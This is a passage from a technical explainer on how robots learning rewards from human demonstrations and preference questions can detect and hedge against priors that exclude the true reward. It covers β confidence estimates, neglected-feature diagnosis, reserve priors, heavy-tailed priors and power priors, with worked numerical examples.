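Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of components in a push, and "the same effect" means the same change in the features the robot has. Suppose a push has only a sideways and a downward component. The person pushes 10 units sideways and 1 unit down, which takes an effort of 101. The easiest way to lower the arm by the same amount is to push 1 unit straight down, which takes an effort of 1, so β is 2 / (2 × 100), or 0.01. Someone who wanted the arm lower might push 10 units down and 1 sideways. That also takes 101,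 but the easiest alternative takes 100, so β is 1.

To find out which values of β to expect, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct one named aspect of the robot's movement. They then calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's list, and it was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. The robot can use these data to estimate the probability that a push concerns a feature it has, and it scales its update accordingly. It therefore learns almost nothing from a push that its features don't explain.

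In a user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature it needed to interpret the correction, and a robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one that treated every push as reliable. In the other half, the two did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This makes sense, since ignoring a confusing push prevents the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

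### When every reward needs a careless person

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to whole demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint distribution over the reward weights and β. The length of the weight vector is fixed at 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise leave every prediction unchanged. If even the best weights fit only with a very low β, the person would have to be acting almost at random under every reward the robot is considering. It is more likely that those rewards leave out something the person cares about.

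A low β also limits the damage automatically. When β is near 0, the robot expects the same behaviour under every reward, so the demonstration barely changes its distribution over rewards. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification in tasks where it works together with a person.

The robot in the cup example could apply the same estimate to preference answers. If it has only the laptop feature, fixing the length at 1 leaves two possible weights, +1 and −1, and β determines how strongly the robot expects the person to follow the weight. With an equal mix of laptop questions and trade-offs, where the closest laptop weight was 0, the best β is also 0, so the robot would notice the problem. But when every question was a trade-off, a weight of −1 with a β of 1 predicted the answers perfectly, so the robot would be confident but wrong.

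Bobu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real demonstrations. They asked 12 people to move the robot's arm from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. In one layout, the robot correctly had low confidence in every reward. In another, some participants' paths around their bodies also stayed well away from a laptop, and the robot became confident that these participants cared about the laptop. Other participants took a short path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, which kept the robot's overall confidence lower than it would have been with a well-specified model.

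False alarms are also possible. In another test, the robot had the right feature, which was the arm's distance from the table summed over the whole path. The best path by that measure drops to the table immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. Under the robot's model, these gradual paths looked like poor attempts, so a single demonstration could leave the robot unsure what the person wanted. With all 12 demonstrations together, it identified the right weights.

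Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a wrong set of rewards from a wrong model of how people act. A person who doesn't care about any of the features would also produce a low β. A low β is therefore a good reason to ask the person a question, but weak evidence of what is missing.

They think a more fundamental problem is that a rich enough set of rewards can explain almost anything. For example, if the set contains a reward to match every possible pattern of answers to ten questions, one of them will fit perfectly even if the person answered by tossing a coin. Only more answers, to more varied questions, can show that no single reward fits them all. A larger set is therefore less likely to exclude the true reward, but if it does, the exclusion is harder to detect.

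### When the answers surprise the prior

Bobu and colleagues' estimate indicates whether any reward fits the data. Under near exclusion, one does, but the prior gives it hardly any probability, a situation statisticians call a prior-data conflict. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, recommend checking first whether the model fits the data under any hypothesis, and only then whether the data conflict with the prior.

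The second check uses a test that Evans and Moshonov proposed in 2006. The learner works out how probable each possible set of answers was before it asked, averaging over its prior. It then adds up the probabilities of all the sets that were no more probable than the one it got. A small total means the answers were very surprising.

Suppose the cup prior assigns a 99.9% probability to a person weight of 0 and 0.1% to the true weight of 2. The robot asks 20 questions, each comparing two paths whose distances from the person differ by 1 unit, and the person picks the farther path 18 times. Under this prior, the probability of getting a count at least as improbable as 18 is about 0.001, so the robot has a clear warning. If the prior had assigned 50% to each weight, 18 would have been the most probable count, and that probability would have been 1.

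The test also gives a rough measure of how badly the prior excluded the truth. Evans and Jang proved in 2011 that, under suitable conditions, the total converges to the prior probability of all hypotheses whose prior density is no higher than that of the true hypothesis. In this example, that limit is 0.001, the probability the prior gave the true weight.

If the robot has no feature for distance from the person, the problem shows up in the first check instead. Every reward in the model then predicts 50%, and a result at least as lopsided as 18 out of 20 has a probability of 0.0004. It is useful to know which check reveals the problem because a missing feature needs a different fix from a neglected one.

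An informative prior can also expose a problem that a vague one would hide. If every question is a trade-off, a prior that allows any laptop weight from −10 to 10 gives no warning that the learned weight of −1 is false. Suppose instead that careful demonstrations had already given the robot a prior concentrated near +1. It would then predict a 27% chance of the person choosing the path nearer the laptop on each question. The person chose that path 15 times out of 20, and under this prediction the probability of 15 or more is about 1 in 100,000. The mismatch would give the robot a reason to look for a problem, though it wouldn't show whether the demonstrations were misleading or a feature was missing.

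Al-Labadi and Evans also show that a conflict between prior and data usually means the conclusions depend heavily on the prior. They measure this dependence by how much better another prior could have predicted the data. In one example, the prior expects about 20% successes in 20 trials. With 3 successes, the conflict test gives 0.71, and the best alternative prior would have predicted the data only 1.4 times as well. With 17 successes, the test gives 0.000006, and the best alternative would have predicted the data about 46,000 times as well, so mixing even a little of it into the original prior would change the conclusions a lot.

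All of these checks need answers that are relevant to the mistake, and a robot that picks questions by information gain may never get such answers. It would help to find out what the demonstrations missed before asking any questions.

### Looking for neglect in the demonstrations

Merker and colleagues proposed a way to do this in May 2026. They noticed that people who pay attention to a feature tend to keep it fairly constant from one demonstration to the next. Someone who is careful about the laptop will pass it at a similar distance each time, while their own distance from the cup, which they aren't thinking about, will vary. The test works as follows:

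1. GPT-5.2 filters out the irrelevant features, which also vary widely and would cause false alarms.
2. The robot calculates the variance of each relevant feature across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for people who attend to the feature and one for people who ignore it. Merker and colleagues build these in advance by simulating demonstrators who care about every possible combination of features.
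4. For every possible set of neglected features, the robot multiplies together the probabilities of the variances it observed. It picks the most probable set.
5. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

For example, suppose a feature's variance is typically 1 when people attend to it and 4 when they don't. (Merker and colleagues find that the variances roughly follow a chi-squared distribution, the usual one for sample variances.) With ten demonstrations, an observed variance of 3.5 is about 260 times as likely if people ignored the feature as if they attended to it. A variance of 2 is only 1.7 times as likely if they ignored it, so the robot can't infer much from it.

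The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to about a million for twenty. This is another reason to remove irrelevant features first.

The fifth step is essential because high variance can also come from real indifference. When the robot finally learns the weights, it assumes that the person attended to the named features in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the original ones.

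In simulations of a robot arm carrying coffee, the demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one of four features, then up to five more. Whichever feature the demonstrator had ignored, the robot did better when it asked about the features the test identified than when it asked about random ones. It did nearly as well as a robot that already knew which feature was missing. The advantage remained when the demonstrator ignored two features, although its size varied between pairs of features.

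Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand in three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers scored the quality of the learned reward as a share of the range between the best and worst available paths. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned.

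Most of this difference seems to come from knowing what people were attending to. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, the ones people gave after hearing the feature named also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it assumed in every condition that people had focused on the neglected feature, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't check whether the variance test works on real people's demonstrations.

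Participants interpreted the request differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people moved the arm as far away as possible, while others showed it a closer but safe working distance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

The test can also fail to detect that a person is neglecting a feature if the feature stays constant for some other reason. If the controls make it easiest to carry the cup 1 unit from the person, someone who never thinks about that distance may still repeat it every time. The low variance would look like careful attention, and the robot would become more confident in the wrong weight.

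### Flattening the prior on neglected features

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who already found demonstrating hard. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues used the same diagnosis to repair the prior, so that the robot could learn the neglected weights from preference queries instead. They first approximate the demonstration-derived prior with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, and then edit it:

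| Diagnosis of the feature | What happens to the prior on its weight |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Keeps the centre and spread learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Becomes flat, so every allowed weight is equally likely |
| Irrelevant | Becomes concentrated around 0, more tightly the surer the language model is |

If the demonstrator ignored the feature, the demonstrations contain no evidence about its weight, so flattening removes only false evidence. In the cup example, flattening would replace a person weight fixed at 0 with a uniform distribution from, say, −10 to 10. Weights between 1.5 and 2.5 would then have a 5% probability, so they would start only about 3 nats behind. The expected information from a question about the person would also rise from zero to 0.53 nats, as much as for the first question about the laptop, so the robot would ask it without a special rule.

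Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, the coffee scene and a scene where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and ignored features, the repaired prior achieved 13.0% more reward after 5 questions, and 11.3% more after 10, than the standard method, which formed its prior from the same demonstrations without correction. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

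These gains are largest when the robot can ask only a few questions. In these simulations, the standard method still gives the neglected weights some probability, so more answers can gradually correct its prior.

Two further comparisons show that much of the benefit comes from removing the misleading evidence about neglected features. Replacing the original distribution with a Gaussian, without editing it, made the results worse. Concentrating the irrelevant weights around 0 helped, but not as much as the full method.

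They also ran the method for a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, past a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected distance to the cat, the standard method's best paths after 10 questions still carried the knife noticeably closer to the cat than the repaired prior's paths, which stayed clear of it. The two methods did about equally well when the demonstrations had neglected where the knife pointed. The available paths varied widely in knife direction, so answers to many of the questions gave information about the preferred direction anyway.

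### Should the robot tell people what it is unsure about?

The robot can also name the neglected feature before each question and ask the person to focus on it. In simulations with only one neglected feature, this worked well at first and then became harmful. The simulated person ignored every other feature, so their answers showed whether they wanted more distance from the laptop but not how much upright carrying they would give up for it. Because the length of the weight vector was limited, the other weights had to shrink as the weight on the named feature grew.

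Real people benefited more in a study with 12 participants. Each person answered 10 questions for each of two neglected features, under all four combinations of a repaired or unrepaired prior and questions with or without explanations. Repairing the prior and explaining the questions each significantly improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and doing both helped most. Explanations also reduced the workload people reported, from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

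The simulated person could easily weigh four features at once, but real people may not be able to. That would explain why naming a feature helped real people more than the simulated person, although the study doesn't test this. Some participants disliked focusing on one feature because they wanted to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should broaden its request as it learns, but they haven't tested a way to do this.

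The study shows how well the repair works under favourable conditions. A simulated demonstrator provided the flawed demonstrations, the researchers told participants which four things to care about, and the robot always had the correct diagnosis.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

If the robot mistakes a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, it throws away good evidence. In the simulations, this sometimes happened with the cup's height above the table in the coffee scene, and the robot started with a worse reward than the right diagnosis would have given it. The robot can recover from this mistake, but it takes time because the robot needs preference answers to relearn what the demonstrations had already shown.

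Missing a neglected feature is worse, because the misleading weight stays in the prior and the robot has little reason to ask about it.

If the method mistakes a relevant feature for an irrelevant one, it can make the prior nearly exclude a true reward that it didn't exclude before. GPT-5.2 judges each feature ten times, and the method treats the feature as irrelevant if most of the votes are for irrelevance. If the vote is unanimous, the prior on that feature's weight becomes about as narrow as the typical prior on a well-demonstrated feature. If that means a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true weight is 0.5, the prior density at the true weight is only about 1/270,000 of its peak. Even with a 6–4 vote, it is about 1/1,800.

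The method doesn't revise the diagnosis when the answers conflict with it. Merker and colleagues leave such revision to future work. A conflict test could help, since a run of answers that favour a supposedly irrelevant feature would be a good reason to flatten that feature's prior too.

### Adding a feature the robot never had

Flattening only works for a feature that is already a candidate. If the designers never gave the robot a feature for distance from the person, there is no weight to flatten, so someone has to add the feature or the robot has to learn it.

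In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert and colleagues proposed a way for people to teach a robot features directly. The person guides the robot from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from right beside their body to the far end of the table. A neural network learns a score that falls steadily along the path. The robot can then learn from demonstrations or corrections how much weight to give the new feature.

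One path takes little effort to provide, but ten recorded positions along it give 45 ordered pairs, since each position should score higher than all the later ones. The pairs overlap a lot, so they carry less information than 45 separate answers, but they all concern the feature the robot is missing. Learning the feature from ordinary preference answers would be harder, because the robot would have to work out what the person cares about and how much at the same time.

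The person still has to know what to teach. A low confidence estimate can alert them to a problem with the robot's model, but it can't show which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues also warned in 2018 that one correction is far too little data to identify a missing feature, because so many features are possible.

After adding the feature, the robot needs to go back to its original demonstrations and answers and redo the inference with both features. Keeping the old weights isn't enough, because the laptop weight may have been substituting for the missing person weight.

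The learner may also need new questions. Suppose every earlier question traded 1 unit of laptop clearance against 1 unit of distance from the person. The answers depend only on the difference between the two weights, which is 1, so laptop and person weights of (−1, 0), (0, 1) and the true (1, 2) all predict them equally well. The learner can't tell from these answers which weights are right, but it could find out by asking a few questions that vary only laptop clearance.

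### Letting the reward take other shapes

The true reward can also be missing because a weighted sum is too simple to express it, as with someone who values distance from the cup only up to 2 units. Suppose that for this person, a path 2 units from the cup is worth 2 more units of reward than a path 1 unit away, and a path 3 units away is worth the same as a path 2 units away. They pick the farther path 88% of the time when the choice is between 1 and 2 units, and 50% of the time when it is between 2 and 3.

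If the robot asks both questions equally often, a weighted sum fits best with a person weight of about 0.8, which predicts 69% for both. Once the robot has enough answers to estimate this weight accurately, the model stops improving. The robot would then give up as much as 0.8 units of laptop clearance to move from 2 to 3 units away from the person, even though this doesn't benefit the person. A model that can assign a separate value to each distance would keep improving and eventually predict both answers correctly.

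A Gaussian process offers this kind of flexibility. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which similar inputs are likely to have similar values. An answer about a path 2 units from the person therefore provides evidence about one 2.1 units away, but very little about one 10 units away. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process to learn rewards from preference queries, and chooses the queries by information gain.

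A robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets illustrates the advantage of a Gaussian process over a weighted sum of features. People can value the targets in any order, so a weighted sum would need several carefully designed features, such as the distance to each target. A Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot, because it can learn a different value for each combination.

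This flexibility requires more data. Eight targets can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so at one bit per answer, learning the full ranking takes at least 16 answers, even if the person makes no mistakes. More features make the problem much worse. If the robot divided each of eight features into five levels, a weighted sum would still have only eight weights to learn, but the levels could combine in 390,625 ways. A Gaussian process doesn't have to learn about each combination separately, but it still needs answers from across the relevant range. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the number of features is small.

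*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) aims to personalise assistive robots. Comparisons are especially time-consuming here because a person has to try each setting before comparing it with the previous one. At the two minutes per comparison that the paper assumes, 200 comparisons would take more than six and a half hours. The method also learns to predict how each setting will affect the person, which helps it choose which one to try next. In simulations, it needed fewer comparisons than methods that chose settings by information gain.

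In their main simulations, they drew the simulated users' rewards from the same kind of Gaussian process that the learner used as its prior. The true reward was therefore always plausible under that prior, so these simulations don't show how well a Gaussian process copes with exclusion.

Real rewards may be less plausible under the prior. The Gaussian process in these papers can get arbitrarily close to any continuous function of its features, so many rewards that would otherwise be excluded exactly are only nearly excluded. But it strongly favours smooth functions. Suppose that, under the prior, the rewards at two nearby distances each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. If the true reward jumps by 1 between them, perhaps because the cup would then touch the person's sleeve, the prior density of that jump is about exp(−25) times the density of no jump. The robot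 would need between 200 and 250 answers comparing just those two distances before the answers counted as much as the prior.

Even a flexible function can't represent the true reward if its inputs leave out a feature the reward depends on. For example, a Gaussian process whose only input is distance from the laptop can't represent a person's preferences about their own safety. It might learn that paths more than 3 units from the laptop are bad because, in the room where the training questions were asked, those paths all passed close to the person. Its predictions would fit so well that a confidence estimate wouldn't reveal a problem until the person sat somewhere else.

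## How much does it help to hold some prior probability in reserve?

A diagnosis of what the demonstrations missed can be wrong, so designers may want a hedge that works without one. The simplest is to give most of the prior probability to the demonstration-derived prior and keep the rest for a broad distribution that the demonstrations didn't shape. If π₀ is the demonstration-derived prior (the base), q is the broad distribution (the reserve prior) and ε is the reserve's share, the mixed prior is

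π(w) = (1 − ε) π₀(w) + ε q(w)

If q gives the true reward some probability, so does the mixture, even when the base gives it none.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced this kind of mixture in 1964 to describe corrupted data. In his model, as *Bayesian Robustness* (2019) describes it, each data point comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary one otherwise. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) applied the formula to priors. Its ε-contamination class contains every prior of this form as q ranges over a set of distributions, where ε is how much error the statistician thinks the base prior might contain. A reserve prior is one member of that class. Medical statisticians often use a reserve prior when they combine a new trial with an older one whose patients may have been different.

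### How the answers move the weight

After some answers, the posterior is still a mixture of the base and the reserve, each updated in the usual way. Let m₀ be the probability the base gave in advance to the answers the person went on to give, averaged over all its rewards, and let m_q be the same for the reserve. In the odds form that Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, use,

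odds on the reserve afterwards = ε / (1 − ε) × m_q / m₀

The weight therefore moves towards whichever part predicted the answers better.

Suppose the base fixes the person weight at 0, as in the cup example, and 5% of the prior probability is held in reserve. The robot asks 20 questions, each a choice between two paths, one of which is 1 unit further from the person. Someone whose true weight is 2 picks the further path about 18 times, compared with about 10 for someone who doesn't care.

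| What the reserve allows for the person weight | Reserve's weight after 18 of 20 | Reserve's weight after 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 99% | 0.001% |
| Anything from −10 to 10, equally likely | 89% | 0.3% |
| Anything from −1,000 to 1,000, equally likely | 7% | 0.003% |

The reserve in the last row also contains the true weight, but nearly all its rewards have weights in the hundreds, positive or negative. A person with such a weight would almost never make a slip, so the two slips in 20 answers count heavily against most of the reserve. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, warn of this effect, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox. Ratta and colleagues calculated an extreme case in which an almost perfectly flat reserve had half the prior probability, yet the base ended up with all the posterior probability however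 badly it conflicted with the data.

The common remedy in trials is a reserve that carries about as much information as one patient's data. Ratta and colleagues argue instead for choosing ε and the breadth together, because the reserve's effect depends roughly on its odds divided by its breadth. To make up for being 100 times as broad, the last reserve in the table would need an ε of 84%. Very broad reserves have an advantage in trials because their centre hardly matters. For rewards, it seems simpler to limit the weights to a sensible range.

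### What the hedge can cost

The cost of the mixture has a simple upper limit. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Multiplying a learner's successive predictions gives the probability it assigned to the whole series of answers, so its total log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. For the mixture, that probability is

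m = (1 − ε) m₀ + ε m_q

Neither term can be negative, so m is at least ε m_q and at least (1 − ε) m₀. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of q alone + ln(1/ε)

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the base alone + ln(1/(1 − ε))

With ε at 0.05, the mixture's total loss is at most 3.0 nats higher than the reserve's and at most 0.05 nats higher than the base's, however many answers there are and whatever the person says. The base alone loses 0.33 nats per answer on questions about the person, or 33 nats over 100 answers.

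In the best case, q consists of the true reward alone and the deficit is 3.0 nats. By the earlier rule of thumb, that takes about 9 answers to make up, at 0.33 nats each. If q is spread evenly over 1,000 rewards, one of which is true, the deficit is ln(20,000), or 9.9 nats, which takes about 30 answers.

The bound only covers prediction, and low log loss doesn't guarantee a good reward. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a regression example in which a Bayesian mixture had lower log loss than the best single hypothesis in its model, but larger squared errors. The bound also compares predictions on the same questions, so it doesn't show that the robot will ask useful ones.

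The reserve also improves the robot's questions. With 5% of the prior probability spread over person weights from −10 to 10, the expected information from a question about the person rises from zero to about 0.027 nats. This exceeds the 0.01-nat penalty that earlier made the robot stop without asking that question. A robot that picks questions by information gain would ask about the person after about 19 answers about the laptop.

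The reserve doesn't make the robot careful before it has asked. The average person weight in that reserve is 0, the same as in the base, so a robot that maximises average reward still carries the coffee right past the person.

### Why the reserve has to come after the demonstrations

Suppose the designers set aside 5% for the true reward before the demonstrations, and the person then gives ten misleading demonstrations that each count one nat against it. Bayes' rule applies the same mistaken likelihood to the reserve as to everything else, so the true reward's probability drops to about 1 in 420,000 and takes about 40 answers to recover instead of 9. In DemPref's case, an early reserve might do nothing, because DemPref starts from a uniform prior and mixing in a uniform reserve leaves it unchanged.

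Medical statisticians correctly add the vague component after learning the prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes software that does this with data from earlier trials. Here ε represents the probability that the earlier data aren't relevant to the new trial. For a robot, ε would be the probability that the demonstrations are a poor guide to what the person wants.

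Adding the reserve late has a Bayesian justification. If the demonstrations have nothing to do with the reward, they are equally probable under every reward and can't shift probability among them. The earlier 10% allowance for neglect worked the same way.

### What the reserve has to contain

A reserve doesn't help if it leaves out the same feature as the base. If neither has a feature for distance from the person, the reserve can only add other laptop weights. With an equal mix of laptop questions and trade-offs, it would converge to a laptop weight of 0, as the base would. The insurance bound still holds, but it only guarantees predictions nearly as good as the reserve's, and the reserve is also wrong.

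The reserve doesn't have to use the same model, though. Designers could give 5% of the prior probability to a larger model that includes all the features they considered and dropped, or to a Gaussian process over those features. This would cover many omissions, but not anything the robot can't measure.

The way of mixing matters as well. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, compare the ordinary mixture with a geometric one, which Gelfand and Dey first studied for this purpose in 1991:

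π(w) ∝ π₀(w)^(1 − ε) × q(w)^ε

The geometric mixture multiplies the two densities, so it is zero wherever the base is zero and can't undo exact exclusion. It hardly helps with near exclusion either. If the true reward's log density under the base is 13.8 nats below a rival's, and q gives both the same density, an ε of 0.05 reduces the gap only to 13.1 nats. Under the ordinary mixture, by contrast, the density at any reward is always at least ε times q.

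### Letting the answers choose the reserve

Berger and Berliner also studied a method that chooses q after seeing the data. It picks the prior in the contamination class that makes the data most probable, which they call the Type-II maximum likelihood prior. Since ε and the base are fixed, this means finding the q with the largest m_q. If any q is allowed, the best q puts all its probability on the single reward that fits the data best. After 18 of 20 answers for the further path, that reward has a person weight of about 2.2, and the reserve's weight rises from 5% to 99%. The result is as good as if the designers had known the true weight in advance.

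The method can overfit if the class of rewards is rich enough to match any pattern of answers. Even for ten answers chosen by coin toss, it finds a reward that gives them a probability of nearly 1, while the base gives them 1 in 1,024. The reserve's weight therefore rises to 98% whatever the person said. The insurance bound doesn't apply here because it requires q to be fixed before the answers arrive.

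Restricting the class reduces this risk. One of Berger and Berliner's classes allows only symmetric distributions with a single peak. If that peak must be at the base's person weight of 0, the method can vary how widely it spreads the reserve but can't single out 2.2. *Robust linear static panel data models using ε-contamination* (Baltagi, Bresson and colleagues, 2014) requires the contamination to be no more concentrated than the base. Its estimate is a weighted average of the base's answer and one that relies more on the data, and the weight shifts towards the second when the data conflict with the base. In the paper's simulations, a version with an extra layer of priors outperformed standard methods. Those simulations estimated regression coefficients, however, and a robot with 15 answers and eight features has much less data.

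The data can also help choose ε. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a method from Egidi and colleagues that estimates the mixing weight and drops the informative prior entirely when it detects a conflict. Picking the best-fitting ε for one person would be too abrupt. The probability of the answers is linear in ε, so the best value is always 0 or 1 unless the two parts fit equally well, and a single answer could flip it. Using records from many people would be more sensible. If the demonstrations of 8 out of 100 earlier users turned out to be misleading, 8% would be a reasonable starting point.

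### Heavy tails

Another hedge is to use a base distribution whose density falls more slowly away from the centre. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* lists the use of such flat-tailed distributions among the procedures that are robust by construction.

In the earlier example of a feature wrongly judged irrelevant, the prior on its weight was a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log density of this prior is 12.5 nats below its peak at a true weight of 0.5, and 50 nats below at a true weight of 1. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the gaps are only 4.5 and 7.1 nats. Keeping the Gaussian but spreading 5% of the prior probability evenly from −1 to 1 does about as well, with a gap of 5.0 nats at both weights.

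The similarity arises because a t-distribution is itself a mixture of normal distributions with different widths, as Weru and colleagues point out, so its tails act like a built-in reserve. They also compared normal and t-distributed reserves in simulated trials with 20 current patients and 15 earlier ones. A normal reserve centred on the earlier result kept pulling the estimate towards that result even under extreme conflict, and the rate of false positives eventually rose to 100%. A t-distributed reserve removed this trend over the range they tested, but produced slightly more false positives under moderate conflict.

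Making the tails heavier doesn't help if the base prior fixes the person weight at exactly 0, because that weight then has no tail. The designers have to add a separate reserve of probability instead.

### Counting the demonstrations for less

The designers could also discount the demonstrations, by raising their likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

π(w | demonstrations) ∝ π(w) × P(demonstrations | w)^η

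The learner can raise the likelihood of the demonstrations to a power η. With η at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0 the learner ignores the demonstrations. Setting η to 0.1 reduces ten nats of evidence against the true reward to one, so the learner needs about 27 fewer answers, but it also weakens good evidence by the same factor.

DemPref's usual β of 0.02 already amounts to raising the likelihood to the power 0.02, because its formula has no normalising constant. When the starting prior is uniform, discounting the likelihood by raising it to the power η is equivalent to geometrically mixing the full demonstration-derived prior with a uniform reserve, with ε equal to 1 − η. Like geometric mixing, discounting therefore can't bring back a reward with zero probability.

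Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a power that shrinks as data accumulate:

η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

Here n is the number of observations, and α is the upper limit on how many they can count as. With α at 10, ten demonstrations count as five and 100 count as about nine. Miller and Dunson derive this by updating on the fact that the data are close to what the model would produce, without assuming an exact match. Their simplest example is a fair coin whose results are sometimes recorded wrongly, so that heads appear 51% of the time. Given enough tosses, ordinary Bayesian inference becomes certain that the coin is biased. With α at 1,250, which allows for errors of about 2 percentage points, the learner keeps a high probability on a fair coin but still concludes that the coin is biased if heads appear 56% of the time. The main drawback is that the learner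 stays too uncertain if the model is better than expected.

To compare these hedges, suppose the true reward and one rival start with equal probability, and each demonstration provides one nat of evidence for or against the true reward. The reserve splits its 5% equally between the two. The table shows the probability of the true reward before any preference queries.

| Hedge | After 10 misleading demonstrations | After 100 misleading demonstrations | After 10 accurate demonstrations |
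|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | Effectively 0 | 99.995% |
| 5% reserve, added afterwards | 2.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Fixed power of 0.1 | 27% | 0.005% | 73% |
| Miller and Dunson's power, with α at 10 | 0.7% | 0.01% | 99.3% |

The fixed power protects best against ten misleading demonstrations but fails against 100, and it loses most of the benefit of accurate ones. The reserve's protection doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Designers can also combine the two. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes one such combination, the "robust power prior", for trials in several regions.

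The best power isn't obvious in advance. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries several values. For each one, it updates on the data one point at a time and measures how well a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next point, on average. It then keeps the power that gave the best predictions. In one example, the task was to fit polynomials to 100 points, about half of which lay exactly at the origin. Ordinary Bayesian inference overfitted badly, while SafeBayes selected a power of about 0.4 and did well. Choosing the power by the usual Bayesian criterion, the probability of the data, gave a value close to 1 and didn't solve the problem.

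However, SafeBayes might not detect a blind spot. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it chooses a low power only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. Ten demonstrations with the same bias are consistent with each other, so the posterior would concentrate on the wrong reward and still predict the next demonstration well. Testing each power on preference answers instead should work better, provided some of the questions concern what the person neglected.

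### Choosing a reserve for rewards

The two sides of the insurance bound suggest that ε needn't be tiny. Raising it from 5% to 50% saves 2.3 nats, or about seven answers, when the reserve is right. When the base is right, a 50% reserve loses at most 0.69 nats in total, or about two answers. The stronger reason to keep ε small is the robot's behavior in the meantime, because a large reserve dilutes what it learned from good demonstrations.

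The choice of q probably matters more. With eight features and a reserve spread over every direction, only about one part in 12,000 of the reserve lies within 20 degrees of the true weights. If the reserve holds 5% of the prior, recovery takes about 38 answers at 0.33 nats each, and most questions would provide less. Suppose instead that the reserve keeps the demonstrated weights and varies only the person weight, from −10 to 10. One part in 20 of the reserve then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and recovery takes about 18 answers at the same rate. A good reserve might therefore have one component for each feature the person could plausibly have neglected.

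Designers could also use a mixture to soften the repair that Merker and colleagues proposed. Flattening the prior on a feature amounts to setting ε to 100% for that feature. If the diagnosis is wrong, the feature's average weight goes to zero despite evidence from the demonstrations that it mattered. Keeping 20% of the probability on the original prior would preserve some of that evidence, and the answers could then be used to update the probability of each prior.

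A mixture also creates practical problems. If the program represents its beliefs with 100 sampled weight vectors, a 5% reserve gets about five of them, and probably none is near the truth. The program should sample the two parts separately and keep track of the probability of each. The posterior can also have two peaks, for example at person weights of 0 and 2. A robot that acts on the average would then use a weight of 1, which neither peak supports. Weru and colleagues treat strongly separated peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict between the prior and the data, and for a robot they would be a good reason to ask another question.

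Most of the evidence for reserve priors comes from medical trials, where the unknown is usually a single number and statisticians don't choose their data by information gain. The closest work in reward learning seems to be *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, by Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021). They argue that when reward functions learned from two sources conflict because at least one of the underlying models is wrong, the agent should retreat to a broader distribution over rewards, and they propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design to do this. In a toy environment, their method struck a good balance between caution and using the information, but every method they tried traded some of one for the other.

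That experiment doesn't show how well a reserve would work when a robot adds it to a prior learned from demonstrations and then asks preference queries. Merker and colleagues' simulations would be well suited to testing this, because the researchers know which features the demonstrator ignored. They could measure how much of the gain from their repaired prior a 5% reserve would achieve without any diagnosis.

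## How can one measure how far the conclusions depend on the prior?

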